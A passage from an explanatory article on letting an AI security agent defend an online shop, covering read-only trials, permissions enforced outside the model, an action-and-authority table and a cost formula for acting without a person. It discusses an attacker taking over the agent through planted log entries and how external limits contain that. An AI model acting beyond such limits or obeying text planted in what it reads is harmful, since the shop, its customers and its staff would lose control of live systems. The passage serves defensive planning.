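If the agent does well, the team can give it its own account with read-only access to live logs, enforced by the logging system. For a few weeks, staff compare the agent's conclusions with their own and read a random sample of the alerts it marked unimportant. Read-only access can still leak information, so the team should remove keys and customers' details from the logs and let the agent contact only its model supplier.

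The limits have to be enforced outside the model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that its users set, which should prevent some accidents, but a trained habit can fail under attack. When the shop's agent is ready to act, it can send its request to a small program that accepts only a few fixed commands. The program might suspend one named key for up to 12 hours, no more than once an hour, and tell a member of staff each time. The agent never gets the password for managing keys, so an attacker who controls the agent can't do anything to the keys that the program doesn't allow.

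David C's rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads, causes a difficulty here. An agent that reads an attacker's log entries would have no privileges at all and could never respond. The shop can relax the rule safely only for actions whose consequences it could tolerate even if an attacker triggered them. It can then add one kind of action at a time, so that if mistakes increase, the team knows which permission to withdraw:

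| Action | If the agent is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an alert | Staff may overlook an attack | Yes, if they check the records in time | From the read-only stage |
| Hold one refund | A customer waits | Yes | Alone, once it has agreed with staff for several weeks |
| Suspend the customer-service agent's key | Staff issue refunds by hand | Yes, within minutes | Alone outside office hours, after a practice run |
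| Change the gateway's code | The service may fail or gain a new flaw | Usually, but not the harm done in the meantime | Proposes a change, which a person approves and releases in stages |
| Delete accounts or records | The shop may lose orders or evidence | Not reliably | Never alone |

A new model behind the agent should go back to reading only, until it has passed the same replay.

### Whether waiting or acting is riskier

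AI developers argue that defenders need to act now. Anthropic warned in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would soon be widely available, and advised organisations to test and install fixes faster. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* argues that defenders are ahead for now because they can show an agent their own code and use the best models, while many attackers depend on models that anyone can download. OpenAI expects this lead to shrink. Binance (2026) estimated that AI is twice as good at exploiting weaknesses as at detecting attacks, though no single ratio can hold for every kind of attack. All three companies have reasons to promote AI, but attackers have in fact been exploiting some flaws faster.

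Many security teams are more worried about giving AI authority before it has proved reliable. "An agent that’s confidently wrong is worse than one that’s slow," one of Flashpoint's respondents said. Respondents also mentioned leaks, cost, regulation and the difficulty of checking what an agent had done. The three outages of 2024 and 2025 also support this caution, even though no AI agent was making decisions, because an automatic change by a trusted defence can do more harm in minutes than many attacks.

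The arguments for speed and for caution are partly about different tasks. The case for speed is strongest when an agent finds flaws and prepares fixes, because it can work on a copy of the code and a person can reject its mistakes. Caution is most justified when an agent acts on live systems. A team can therefore start using an agent to scan its code this month without allowing it to delete anything.

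For live systems, the choice depends on the action. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, W the extra loss from waiting for a person, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Letting the agent act alone is worthwhile if

q × W > (1 − q) × C

Suppose the shop's agent suspects on Friday evening that a thief is using the customer-service key, and only 5% of such alarms are real. A false suspension costs $200 in staff time and delayed refunds. A real thief would take $50 a minute, so suspending the key after ten minutes would limit the loss to $500, compared with $189,000 if the theft continued until Monday morning. The agent should suspend the key, because doing so saves $9,425 on average and costs $190 on average.

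During office hours, a person could look at the alarm within ten minutes. Waiting would then cost an extra $500 if the alarm were real, or $25 on average, so the agent should ask first. An action that is harder to undo needs much better evidence. If wiping a server by mistake would cost $100,000 and waiting would cost $10,000, the agent would have to be right more than 90% of the time.

Ordinary limits can make an autonomous defender unnecessary. If refunds were capped at $1,000 a day, the thief could take at most $4,000 by Monday morning. Suspending the key after the first $500 would then save an expected $175, slightly less than the $190 cost of false alarms. The shop might therefore prefer the cap and an on-call rota to another agent.

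The hardest number to find is q. It differs between kinds of action, and an attacker can lower it by deliberately setting off false alarms. Flashpoint and Arctic Wolf measured how much people use and trust AI, not how often it is wrong. Suppliers could help settle the argument by publishing how often their agents took each kind of action, how often customers reversed it and how much time it saved. A team can collect the same figures during its read-only trial by recording what the agent would have done and what staff decided.
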